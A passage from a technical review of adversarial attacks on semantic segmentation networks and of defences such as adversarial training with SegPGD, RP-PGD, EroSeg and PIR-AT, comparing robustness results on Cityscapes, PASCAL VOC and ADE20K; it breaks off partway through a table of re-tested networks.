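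In their 2021 overview, Bär and colleagues wrote that the effect of adversarial training was still marginal and that nobody knew how many attacked images, or which kind, a network needs. They preferred to clean the image before the network sees it, using two methods. Image quilting replaces every patch of 5×5 pixels with the most similar of a million patches from clean images. Non-local means replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look alike. In their pictures, the two methods together largely restored pedestrians that an attack had removed from ICNet's label map. But the attacker did not know about the cleaning step, and Bär and colleagues concede that earlier work had broken similar defences by approximating that step's gradient.

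### SegPGD: first the pixels that are still correct

Gu and colleagues kept the mix of half clean and half attacked images but improved the attack. Three steps of PGD are far too few for a good training attack because pixels the network already misclassifies dominate the cross-entropy gradient.

SegPGD splits the loss in two. In the formula, $P^T$ is the set of pixels that the network still labels correctly, $P^F$ is the set it labels wrongly, and $HW$ is the number of pixels:

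$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

At the first of $T$ steps, $\lambda$ is 0 and only the correctly labelled pixels count. It approaches one half towards the last step, so all pixels then count almost equally.

Suppose that raising one colour value by one level adds 0.2 to the loss of a pixel that is still classified correctly and subtracts 0.5 from the loss of a misclassified one. PGD adds the two changes, gets −0.3, and lowers the value, which increases the loss of the misclassified pixel but reduces the loss of the correct one. SegPGD gives the misclassified pixel no weight at the first step, so it raises the value. At the last of ten steps, $\lambda$ is 0.45 and the weighted sum is 0.11 − 0.225 = −0.115, so SegPGD lowers the value to keep the misclassified pixel wrong.

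An older attack, Dense Adversary Generation, counts only the pixels that the network still labels correctly at each step. Gu and colleagues found this less effective, because the pixels it ignores can flip back to the correct label.

SegPGD needs no more gradient computations than PGD, so it costs the same in training.

### RP-PGD: three groups of pixels

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RP-PGD*, argue that SegPGD does not distinguish pixels the network mislabelled on the clean image from pixels the attack flipped. In their test on PASCAL VOC, fewer than 1% of the pixels that were wrong from the start became correct during 100 steps of PGD, so an attacker can almost ignore them. The attacker still needs to target the pixels the attack has flipped, because those tend to flip back.

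RP-PGD therefore uses three weights, which depend on the current step $i$ out of $N$ and always add up to one:

$$\lambda_1 = \frac{2N-i}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_2 = \frac{i-1}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_3 = \frac{1}{2N}$$

The weight $\lambda_1$ applies to pixels that have been correct at every step so far, $\lambda_2$ to pixels that the attack has flipped at least once, and $\lambda_3$ to pixels that were wrong on the clean image. In a ten-step attack, the weights begin at 0.95, 0 and 0.05 and end at 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

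The attack also targets the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each pixel before assigning a class. Zhang and colleagues average these lists over all pixels of a class that are still classified correctly, and call the average the class's prototype. The attack then makes the prototypes of different classes more similar, which in a street scene would make people harder to tell apart from vegetation, for example. This part has a weight of 0.25 in the attacker's objective, and the part based on pixel groups has 0.75.

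A 100-step attack on an adversarially trained PSPNet, aimed only at the pixels it still classified correctly, left an mIoU of 13.4% on PASCAL VOC. Adding the pixels the attack had already flipped reduced the mIoU to 10.1%, adding the pixels that were wrong from the start reduced it to 9.8%, and adding the prototypes reduced it to 7.7%.

### What stronger training attacks achieve

The table combines both papers' Cityscapes results for PSPNet. Each row is a network trained against the named attack, with the listed number of steps per training image. The last three columns give results under PGD attacks at test time.

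| Training attack | Clean | C&W | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3% | 35.2% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 25.2% | 13.0% |
| RP-PGD, 3 steps | 71.6% | 38.6% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9% | 27.8% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
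| RP-PGD, 7 steps | 70.1% | 31.5% | 30.7% | 28.8% | 26.0% |

The better attacks help a lot when training uses three attack steps. SegPGD raises mIoU under a 100-step attack from 4.0% with plain PGD to 13.0%, and hardly changes the clean score. With seven steps, it adds only 0.3 points over plain PGD. Lengthening PGD from three steps to seven adds 18.8 points, but it also raises training compute from about 2.5 to 4.5 times that of normal training, so a developer with limited compute still has reason to prefer a stronger short attack.

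The ranking of the networks depends on the test attack. Against C&W or ten steps of PGD, three-step training seems better than seven-step training for every method in the table, but against 100 steps of PGD the order reverses. Between 10 and 100 steps, the network trained on three steps of PGD loses almost all of its score, whereas the one trained on seven steps loses only about three points. Three-step training seems to teach a network to withstand short attacks, so testing it only with short attacks makes it look more robust than it is.

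RP-PGD leads in every column of attacked images, but some of its lead may come from differences in how two groups trained their networks. Zhang and colleagues say they ran each experiment seven times and averaged the results, but their rows for PGD and SegPGD match those of Gu and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they probably reused Gu and colleagues' results.

Even 100 steps of PGD do not measure the worst case. Zhang and colleagues trained a DeepLabv3 against three-step RP-PGD, and it scored 22.7% on Cityscapes under 100 steps of white-box PGD. It scored only 16.7% when they attacked it with noise computed on a hardened PSPNet, using 100 steps of RP-PGD. The second attack did more damage without access to the DeepLabv3 than PGD did with full access, so a white-box RP-PGD attack would presumably lower the score further.

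### EroSeg: from uncertain pixels outwards

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, consider how certain the network is about each pixel as well as whether it is right. Segmentation networks use a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, which dampens noise aimed at the whole image at once. The paper's attack, EroSeg, starts with the pixels whose labels are easiest to change and spreads from there, so the surroundings of the harder pixels are already wrong when it reaches them.

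The attack selects correctly labelled pixels whose highest class probability is below a threshold. The threshold starts at $\tau_0 = 0.8$ and rises with every step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\, e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

This gives 91% at the first step, 96% at the second and 98% at the third. A pixel on a pedestrian's outline with a 70% probability for "person" is a target at the first step, while a pixel in the middle of her coat with a 97% probability becomes one at the third. Song and colleagues observe that pixels at the edges of objects and in small foreground objects are generally the easiest to disturb, and a distant pedestrian has both kinds.

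They also give foreground pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, treating class 0 as background. That suits PASCAL VOC, which has a background class, but Cityscapes has none, and its class 0 is usually road. If they applied the rule unchanged, buildings and sky got the same weight as pedestrians.

The table shows their results for DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes with seven-step training attacks.

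| Training attack | Clean | C&W | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.09% | 13.67% | 4.04% | 1.54% |
| PGD | 46.69% | 40.73% | 30.61% | 21.92% |
| SegPGD | 45.04% | 39.03% | 28.90% | 20.01% |
| RP-PGD | 50.54% | 40.53% | 32.84% | 24.62% |
| EroSeg | 50.94% | 43.28% | 33.06% | 25.41% |

EroSeg training raises mIoU under a 20-step attack from 1.54% to 25.41% and lowers mIoU on clean images by about nine points. It beats RP-PGD by 0.8 points under the 20-step attack. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, but in Xu and colleagues' experiments standard adversarial training varied by about one point.

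SegPGD training does worse here than plain PGD training, by 1.9 points on DeepLabv3 and 4.7 on PSPNet, although Gu and colleagues found it slightly better with the same number of steps. The undefended networks also differ. Song and colleagues' DeepLabv3 scores 60.1% on clean images, while Gu and colleagues' scored 73.8% with the same type of feature-extracting layers. Scores from the two papers therefore cannot be ranked together, and a published lead of a point or two for one training attack may not hold when another laboratory repeats the experiment.

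### Which attacks the researchers used as a test

All of these studies test mainly with gradient attacks that raise the cross-entropy, but for very different numbers of steps.

| Study | Attack used in training | Attacks used to test the hardened networks |
|---|---|---|
| Klingner and colleagues | none | random noise, FGSM, PGD |
| Xu and colleagues | BIM, 3 steps | BIM up to 7 steps (10 and 20 as a check on PASCAL VOC), DeepFool, C&W |
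| Gu and colleagues | PGD and SegPGD, 3 or 7 steps | PGD up to 100 steps, SegPGD with 100 steps, DeepFool, C&W |
| Zhang and colleagues | RP-PGD, 3 or 7 steps | PGD up to 100 steps, SegPGD, RP-PGD, DeepFool, C&W |
| Song and colleagues | EroSeg, 3 or 7 steps | PGD with 10 and 20 steps, C&W |

Xu, Gu, Zhang and their colleagues also used a version of BIM that limits the total size of the noise instead of the largest single change.

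Gu and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks against their own attack, SegPGD. On PASCAL VOC, 100 steps of SegPGD reduced the PSPNet trained on seven-step SegPGD to 17.0%, compared with 19.2% under PGD. The network trained on three-step PGD fell to 9.7% under SegPGD and 13.9% under PGD.

The newest paper, by Song and colleagues, has the weakest test. Its attacks, PGD and C&W, date from 2017 and 2016 and stop at 20 steps, although Gu and colleagues had shown four years earlier that results can change a lot between 20 and 100 steps. The steps may also have been very small. The paper lists a setting $\alpha = 0.001$ without defining it. If $\alpha$ is the step size, as it usually is, 20 steps can move a colour value by at most 5.1 levels, less than the budget of eight.

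They present EroSeg as a stronger attack than PGD, SegPGD and RP-PGD. On PASCAL VOC, it brought the mIoU below 3% within ten steps. However, they did not report how the networks trained with EroSeg score under EroSeg attack.

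## Stronger attacks, and training from a robust backbone

The studies in the previous section tested their networks mainly with attacks that increase the cross-entropy loss. Croce and colleagues showed why such attacks work poorly on segmentation networks and built a stronger test. Under it, a network hardened with DDC-AT, which trains on half clean and half attacked images, labelled almost no pixels correctly when the noise was about a quarter as strong as in training. The same team then trained far more robust networks by starting from an adversarially trained image classifier. Their results come from everyday photographs and general scenes, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment on street images.

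### Why cross-entropy wastes the attacker's effort

PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each colour value. A classifier has a single label and a single loss per image, so the size of the gradient makes no difference to the attack. In segmentation the gradient is a sum over all pixels, and the pixels with the largest contributions decide its sign. The chain rule splits each contribution into two factors:

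$$\nabla_x \sum_a L(u_a, y_a) = \sum_a \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\, \nabla_x u_{ak}$$

Here $u_{ak}$ is the logit of pixel $a$ for class $k$, and $\nabla_x u_{ak}$ describes how that logit responds to changes in the image. The factor $\partial L / \partial u_{ak}$ depends on the loss and determines how much weight the pixel gets in the attack.

For cross-entropy, the pull is $p_y - 1$ on the logit of the correct class $y$ and $p_k$ on the logit of every other class. The squared length of this list of numbers is $(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{k \ne y} p_k^2$. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to $1-p_y$, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which gives $(1-p_y)^2/(K-1)$. It can't exceed $1-p_y$, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Together these limits give

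$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + 1 - p_y$$

Both bounds rise as $p_y$ falls. With 19 classes, the squared length of the gradient is between 0.011 and 0.11 for a pixel to which the network gives a 90% probability of the correct class, and between 1.03 and 1.97 for a pixel at 1%. The badly misclassified pixel therefore has a gradient at least three times as long as that of the pixel the attacker still has to change.

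Suppose an attack has made the network label 300 of a pedestrian's 1,000 pixels as vegetation, with a 1% probability left for "person", while the other 700 are still labeled "person" with 90% probability. Counting only the gradient on the "person" logit, the misclassified pixels contribute 300 × 0.99 = 297 and the correct ones 700 × 0.1 = 70. About four fifths of the gradient therefore comes from pixels that are already misclassified.

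### Losses that concentrate on the remaining pixels

Croce and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with loss functions that limit or remove the pull of misclassified pixels. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The two distributions are the network's output $p$ and the correct answer $e_y$, which puts 100% on the right class. With $m$ as their average and $D_{KL}$ as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure of the same kind, the loss is

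$$L_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + D_{KL}(e_y \,\|\, m)\big), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + e_y)$$

It can't rise above $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whereas the cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{JS}}{\partial u_k} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log\!\Big(\frac{p_y}{1+p_y}\Big)\,(\delta_{yk} - p_k)$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. As $p_y$ approaches zero, the factor $p_y$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the pull disappears.

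Masked cross-entropy keeps the usual loss for pixels that the network still labels correctly and simply sets it to zero for all others. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the correct logit under each loss. The overall scale of a column has no effect on an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, so only comparisons within a column matter.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon | Masked cross-entropy |
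|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.10 |
| 60% (correct) | 0.40 | 0.118 | 0.40 |
| 10% (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0 |
| 1% (wrong) | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0 |

For the half-erased pedestrian, the Jensen-Shannon loss gives the 700 correct pixels 77% of the total pull, compared with 19% under cross-entropy.

Gu and colleagues found this kind of masking less effective, because the ignored pixels can flip back to the correct label. In tests by Croce and colleagues, however, masked cross-entropy was the best single attack on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 combinations of network and noise budget. They conjecture that a large budget pushes wrong pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely return, while a small budget leaves many near it, where the attack should not ignore them. The results for their most robust type of network fit this explanation. At a budget of 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon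 loss was slightly stronger, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct against 89.2% for masked cross-entropy. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy was much stronger, leaving 31.5% correct against 38.6%.

### Attacking mIoU instead of pixel accuracy

An attacker can't directly minimise mIoU one image at a time, because the standard score pools the pixel counts of all test images. Croce and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. Dropping the false positives from the denominator of IoU can only make the fraction larger, and what remains is the share of a class's $N_s$ pixels that the network labels correctly:

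$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

The right-hand side splits into separate contributions from each image, in which every correct pixel of class $s$ counts $1/N_s$. The attacker therefore multiplies each pixel's masked cross-entropy by $1/N_s$, taking the class counts from the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

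With the class-balanced loss, if vegetation fills 15% of all pixels and people 1%, each person pixel counts 15 times as much as a vegetation pixel. This should suit an attack on pedestrians better than plain cross-entropy. The loss doesn't balance individuals within a class, though, so a close pedestrian of 30,000 pixels still counts 30 times as much as a distant one of 1,000. Among the five single attacks compared, the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU in 15 of the 18 cases.

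### Starting with too much noise

Croce and colleagues run all their losses with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is still rising. Masked losses can jump when a pixel switches between correctly and incorrectly classified, which would make that rule unreliable, so the attack applies the mask only when computing the gradient.

Their early attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used, but a larger noise budget eventually drove the accuracy to zero. This ruled out gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attacker although the network is not robust. The gradients were useful, but the attack failed to find a good solution within the small budget.

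The remedy is to start with more noise than the budget allows and then reduce it. Of 300 steps, the first 90 use twice the budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. With a budget of eight levels, a colour value of 120 can move between 104 and 136 in the first stage, 108 and 132 in the second, and 112 and 128 in the third. Each later stage starts from the previous result, clipped to the new range.

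In almost every case, this schedule left fewer pixels correctly classified on a hardened network than either 300 steps at a constant budget or three restarts of 100 steps each. The attack's advantage was largest at 12/255.

### SEA keeps the worst result for each image

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs the Jensen-Shannon, masked and class-balanced attacks for 300 steps each and keeps whichever does the most damage. For pixel accuracy, the tester picks the attack that leaves the fewest correct pixels in each image. For mIoU, the best attack for one image depends on the choices for the others, and there are too many combinations to try them all. SEA therefore starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU overall, then goes through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack if that lowers mIoU, until no switch helps. This usually takes five to ten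 rounds and almost no extra computation, because the pixel counts are already known.

Each attack makes the ensemble slightly stronger. On a hardened network at 8/255, leaving out any one attack raised the network's accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.2% and 73.2%. Extending each run to 500 steps lowered accuracy and mIoU by only about 0.1 points, and changing the random starting points changed the results by a few tenths of a point.

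The table compares SEA with SegPGD and with CosPGD, an attack that gives less weight to pixels whose output has already moved far from the correct label. All single attacks used 300 steps. Each entry gives the remaining pixel accuracy and mIoU, in per cent.

| Network | Noise budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 2/255 | 7.1 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| DDC-AT, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 4.5 / 3.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
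| PIR-AT, PASCAL VOC | 8/255 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| PIR-AT, PASCAL VOC | 12/255 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| Two-step adversarial training, ADE20K | 1/255 | 18.3 / 4.4 | 9.9 / 2.2 | 0.8 / 0.0 |

The DDC-AT network labelled 92.8% of pixels correctly on clean images and 0.2% under noise of 2/255. The new losses weren't needed to show its weakness, because SegPGD with 300 steps had already brought its accuracy below 4%. They matter more for networks that are partly robust. At 12/255, the network trained with PIR-AT, the method the paper introduces, keeps nearly three times as much mIoU under SegPGD as under SEA, so testing with SegPGD alone would greatly overstate its robustness.

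An attack that looks strong on undefended networks can be far too weak to test a defence. ALMA prox searches for the smallest noise that makes a network misclassify 99% of an image's pixels. On an undefended network, it performed about as well as the attacks of Croce and colleagues. On a hardened one, with noise of up to 32 levels, it failed on 77% of 160 test images, while masked cross-entropy alone failed on none.

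SEA uses only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so it could still overestimate the robustness of a network with masked gradients. Croce and colleagues consider this unlikely for adversarially trained networks but call for strong black-box attacks to complement SEA.

### Training from a classifier that is already hardened

A segmentation network's backbone, the large part that extracts features from the image, usually starts with the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Only the decoder, which turns features into labels, starts from random weights. An ordinary classifier is a poor starting point for adversarial training because its features are easy to attack. The ConvNeXt-T classifier that Croce and colleagues used for comparison labels 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but none under attack at 4/255.

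Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models AT (PIR-AT) changes only the starting weights of the backbone, which come from a classifier already adversarially trained on ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-T classifier scores 72.7% on clean images and 49.5% under attack at 4/255. The developer then trains the whole segmentation network only on attacked images, using five steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 2.55 levels. Five steps cover 12.75 levels, more than the eight-level range in which a pixel value can move, so the attack can reach any point in the range. The three steps used by Xu and colleagues could only just reach the edge.

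The training attack uses ordinary cross-entropy despite its weaknesses. Croce and colleagues tried their new losses in training and saw no improvement. They attribute this to the small weight the Jensen-Shannon loss gives to pixels the network already gets confidently wrong, which is also what makes it a good attack. Training with that loss would barely correct a network that confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a hedge.

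They also train the network to recognise the background, which other studies often leave out of the loss. An attacker is likely to target the background too, because it is as easy to make the network mistake background for an object as the reverse.

The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU (both in per cent) under SEA for networks trained with five attack steps. UPerNet and Segmenter are decoder designs, and ViT-S is a small transformer.

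| Dataset and network | Score | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | accuracy | 90.6 | 81.5 | 50.6 | 12.9 |
| PASCAL VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | mIoU | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | accuracy | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 28.1 |
| PASCAL VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | mIoU | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | accuracy | 70.5 | 55.5 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
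| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | mIoU | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | accuracy | 69.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | mIoU | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

An undefended UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T fell to 4.9% accuracy and 0.6% mIoU on PASCAL VOC under noise of one intensity level. The PIR-AT network is much more robust and keeps most of its score at four levels, but at eight, the budget most studies use, it loses more than half of its mIoU. Its 71.7% accuracy at eight levels makes that result look better than it is. Halmosi and colleagues count 74% of the validation pixels as background, so a network that labeled every pixel background would score about as well. They also found that these networks tend to miss small objects under attack.

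Only part of the gain comes from the robust starting weights. At 8/255, PIR-AT on a PSPNet with ResNet-50, the combination that Xu and Gu and their colleagues used, keeps an mIoU of 11.2%. On UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, PIR-AT keeps 34.6%, and ordinary adversarial training without those weights keeps 28.2%. Changing the architecture therefore appears to help more than changing the starting weights, though the two effects are hard to separate because the robust ResNet-50 was a weaker classifier to begin with (35.0% on ImageNet at 4/255).

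PIR-AT also lowers clean performance, and by more on ADE20K than on PASCAL VOC. On PASCAL VOC, mIoU falls from 77.2% to 75.2%. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes and many small objects, it falls from 41.1% for an ordinarily trained network to 31.7% with the background included, a loss of almost a quarter.

### How much training time it saves

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because of the attack steps and the extra passes over the data. Starting from a robust backbone removes most of the need for extra passes. The table gives the mIoU of UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T on PASCAL VOC, and the computation relative to 50 passes of normal training.

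| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Passes | Computation | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hardened | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Hardened | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

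With two attack steps and 50 passes, training from an ordinary backbone produced no robustness, although the same recipe is enough to harden an ImageNet classifier. Training from a hardened backbone with the same amount of computation produced a robust network. With five steps, 50 passes from the hardened backbone matched 300 from the ordinary one. On ADE20K, 32 passes from the hardened backbone gave a higher mIoU under attack than 128 from the ordinary one, but a slightly lower mIoU on clean images (25.2% against 26.1%).

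The reduction in compute depends on someone else having already hardened the classifier. Croce and colleagues point out that such classifiers are freely available for several architectures. One of the least compute-intensive they used was trained for 50 passes over ImageNet with two attack steps. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, while the PASCAL VOC training set has 8,498. Even though ImageNet's pictures are smaller, hardening the classifier processes roughly 17 times as many pixels as the five-step PIR-AT run that follows. A developer who wants an architecture with no hardened classifier has to do that training too.

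### TsallisPGD shifts its aim during the attack

A later attack offers an independent check of these scores. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace the cross-entropy with the Tsallis cross-entropy, which has an adjustable parameter $q$:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. With $q = -2$, a pixel at 90% probability keeps $0.9^3$, or 73%, of its usual pull, and a pixel at 1% keeps a millionth of it. A lower bound on the pull peaks at a probability of

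$$p_y^{\star} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

so the attacker can choose which pixels to concentrate on. The peak lies at 75% for $q=-2$, at 50% for $q=0$, and moves towards zero as $q$ approaches 1.

Matyasko and colleagues first tried fixed values of $q$ and found that the best one depended on the dataset, the network, the noise budget and the score. The attacks differed only in their loss, so the experiment is also a clean test of the case against cross-entropy. Against the PIR-AT network on PASCAL VOC, with a noise budget of 12/255, ordinary cross-entropy left 52.4% of the pixels correct and the best fixed value of $q$ left 31.5%.

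Their final attack raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 over 300 steps. It first targets pixels that the network labels correctly and fairly confidently, and it ends as an ordinary cross-entropy attack. They chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then used it unchanged. Like the attacks in SEA, it uses APGD and starts with more noise than the attack limit allows.

On Cityscapes, they attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT and an undefended one. The table gives pixel accuracy and mIoU in per cent.

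| Noise budget | Undefended | DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.3 / 68.6 | 94.9 / 64.7 |
| 0.25/255 | 7.2 / 5.6 | 62.9 / 32.8 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 27.3 / 14.1 |
| 1/255 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.1 / 2.1 |

DDC-AT makes the network harder to attack than an undefended one, but almost only when the noise is too weak to store in an ordinary image file. Such files store colours in whole levels, and an attack of one level makes the hardened network label 96% of a street scene wrongly. At that strength, CosPGD and masked cross-entropy (mIoU of 1.5% and 1.6%) did slightly more damage than the new attack, TsallisPGD, so the failure doesn't depend on TsallisPGD.

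The PIR-AT networks held up much better. At 8/255 on PASCAL VOC, TsallisPGD reduced accuracy to 72.8% and mIoU to 39.0%, while SEA had reduced them to 71.7% and 34.6%. At 12/255, TsallisPGD reduced them to 30.7% and 9.7%, and SEA to 28.1% and 5.5%. A single run of TsallisPGD was therefore weaker than SEA's ensemble of three runs. When Matyasko and colleagues combined several runs with different fixed values of $q$, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 71.2%, half a point below SEA. A different group using a different loss thus found nearly the same accuracy two years later, which is good evidence that the PIR-AT scores don't depend on one particular attack. The evidence would be stronger if the two attacks did not share an optimiser and a noise-budget schedule.

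Across 21 combinations of network and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank of the six single attacks for both accuracy and mIoU. Matyasko and colleagues left the class-balanced loss out of that ranking, although it is the part of SEA that targets mIoU. On PASCAL VOC, that loss alone had reduced the PIR-AT network to 38.4% at 8/255 and 6.7% at 12/255, lower than TsallisPGD did at either budget. For testing rare classes such as "rider", the older loss may still be the better choice.

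### No hardened backbone for street scenes

Croce and colleagues trained only on PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, and no PIR-AT network for Cityscapes seems to have appeared since. When Matyasko and colleagues picked the strongest hardened network available for each dataset, they used PIR-AT for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, but had to use DDC-AT, a method from 2020, for Cityscapes.

The computation needed for training does not obviously explain the gap. At 1024×512 pixels, one pass over the 2,975 Cityscapes training images covers about 1.56 billion pixels, compared with 1.90 billion for one pass over PASCAL VOC at the size Croce and colleagues used. Their code and robust networks are public. Full-size Cityscapes frames would take four times as much computation as 1024×512 ones, which a car maker could still manage.

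The closest recent work on Cityscapes is EroSeg, the training attack of Song and colleagues, but its networks use ResNet-50 backbones, the type that gave the weakest PIR-AT result. It is therefore unknown whether a robust ConvNeXt backbone would protect street scenes as well as it protects photographs of single objects. ADE20K is a closer comparison to street scenes because its scenes are also crowded, and the mIoU under attack was much lower on ADE20K than on the single-object photographs.

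Networks trained without adversarial training are not robust enough to replace those trained with it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) ran 2,052 tests on 76 trained segmentation networks across four datasets, with attacks of up to 20 steps. At a budget of 8/255, almost all the networks failed completely, so the scores could not be used to compare designs. Scores on clean images have improved over the years without a matching gain in robustness. Some newer designs with large backbones, such as SegFormer and InternImage, partly withstood attacks that limit the total size of the noise, but not attacks that limit the largest change to a single value.

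### Backbones too large to retrain

The backbones of 2025 and 2026 pose a different problem, because developers often don't train them further for a new task. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a backbone with seven billion weights that learned from images without human labels. For segmentation, its developers kept the backbone frozen and trained only a decoder of 927 million weights. The model reached an mIoU of 63.0%, equalling the best earlier score.

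Adversarial training of the decoder alone would leave the frozen backbone as easy to attack as before. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) tested such attacks on DINOv2, the previous generation. An attacker who did not know what task the features served could still turn them almost at right angles to their clean values, so that the two had very little in common. In segmentation on ADE20K, PGD left mIoU scores of 2.8%, 3.1%, 4.5% and 4.7% for the four backbone sizes, so size made a difference of less than two points. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacked DeepLabV3+ networks built on a range of backbones, and their scores on PASCAL VOC fell by 73–83%.

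Some methods harden such backbones without fully retraining them. *Robustness Tokens* adds a few learned inputs, which the transformer processes together with the image, and reports large gains in both classification and segmentation under white-box attack. *Robust SAM* (2025) starts from SAM, a general network that outlines objects on request. The paper argues that adversarial training of all SAM's weights would take too much computation and could make the network forget what it had learned. It instead adapts a small fraction of the weights, using singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and their strengths. SAM does not name the objects it outlines, so another network would still have to label a robust outline of a pedestrian as "person".

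*Dithering Defense* (2026) changes the image rather than the network. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few permitted levels and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels, which can remove small differences between a clean and an attacked value. The paper tests it on DINOv2 and on PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. PaliGemma's image encoder stays frozen, and the paper argues that adversarial training would require retraining the entire model. As with other defences that clean up the image, a good result against an attacker who ignores the dithering would be weak evidence of robustness.

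PIR-AT would need a hardened version of such a backbone to start from. Hardening it with two attack steps per image would roughly triple the computation of each pass, and a pass already takes far more computation with seven billion weights than with ConvNeXt-T. Even for the much smaller networks of 2024, Halmosi and colleagues left combinations of backbones, architectures and training settings largely unexplored, and gave the prohibitive amount of computation as the main reason.

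## Re-testing 22 hardened networks with ten attacks

Image classifiers almost always lose accuracy on clean images when adversarial training makes them robust. The best-known hardened segmentation networks, however, seemed to resist attacks while performing nearly as well on clean images as ordinary networks. This led Halmosi and colleagues at the University of Szeged in Hungary to suspect that the published robustness scores came from tests that were too weak.

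The re-test used ten attacks on 22 hardened networks, with a noise budget of 8/255, and kept the worst result for each image. On Cityscapes, the networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images lost almost all of their score. Networks trained only on attacked images kept part of theirs, but on clean images they reached only about half the mIoU of an ordinary network.

### The networks

Ten of the 22 networks label Cityscapes scenes, and the other twelve label everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC. Twenty use PSPNet or DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, and these differ in the training attack and the share of attacked images in each batch.

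| Training attack | Attacked images per batch | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT | 50% | Xu and colleagues |
| PGD, 3 steps | 50% | Xu and colleagues |
| PGD, 3 steps | 100% | Halmosi and colleagues |
| SegPGD | 50% | Halmosi and colleagues |
| SegPGD | 100% | Halmosi and colleagues |

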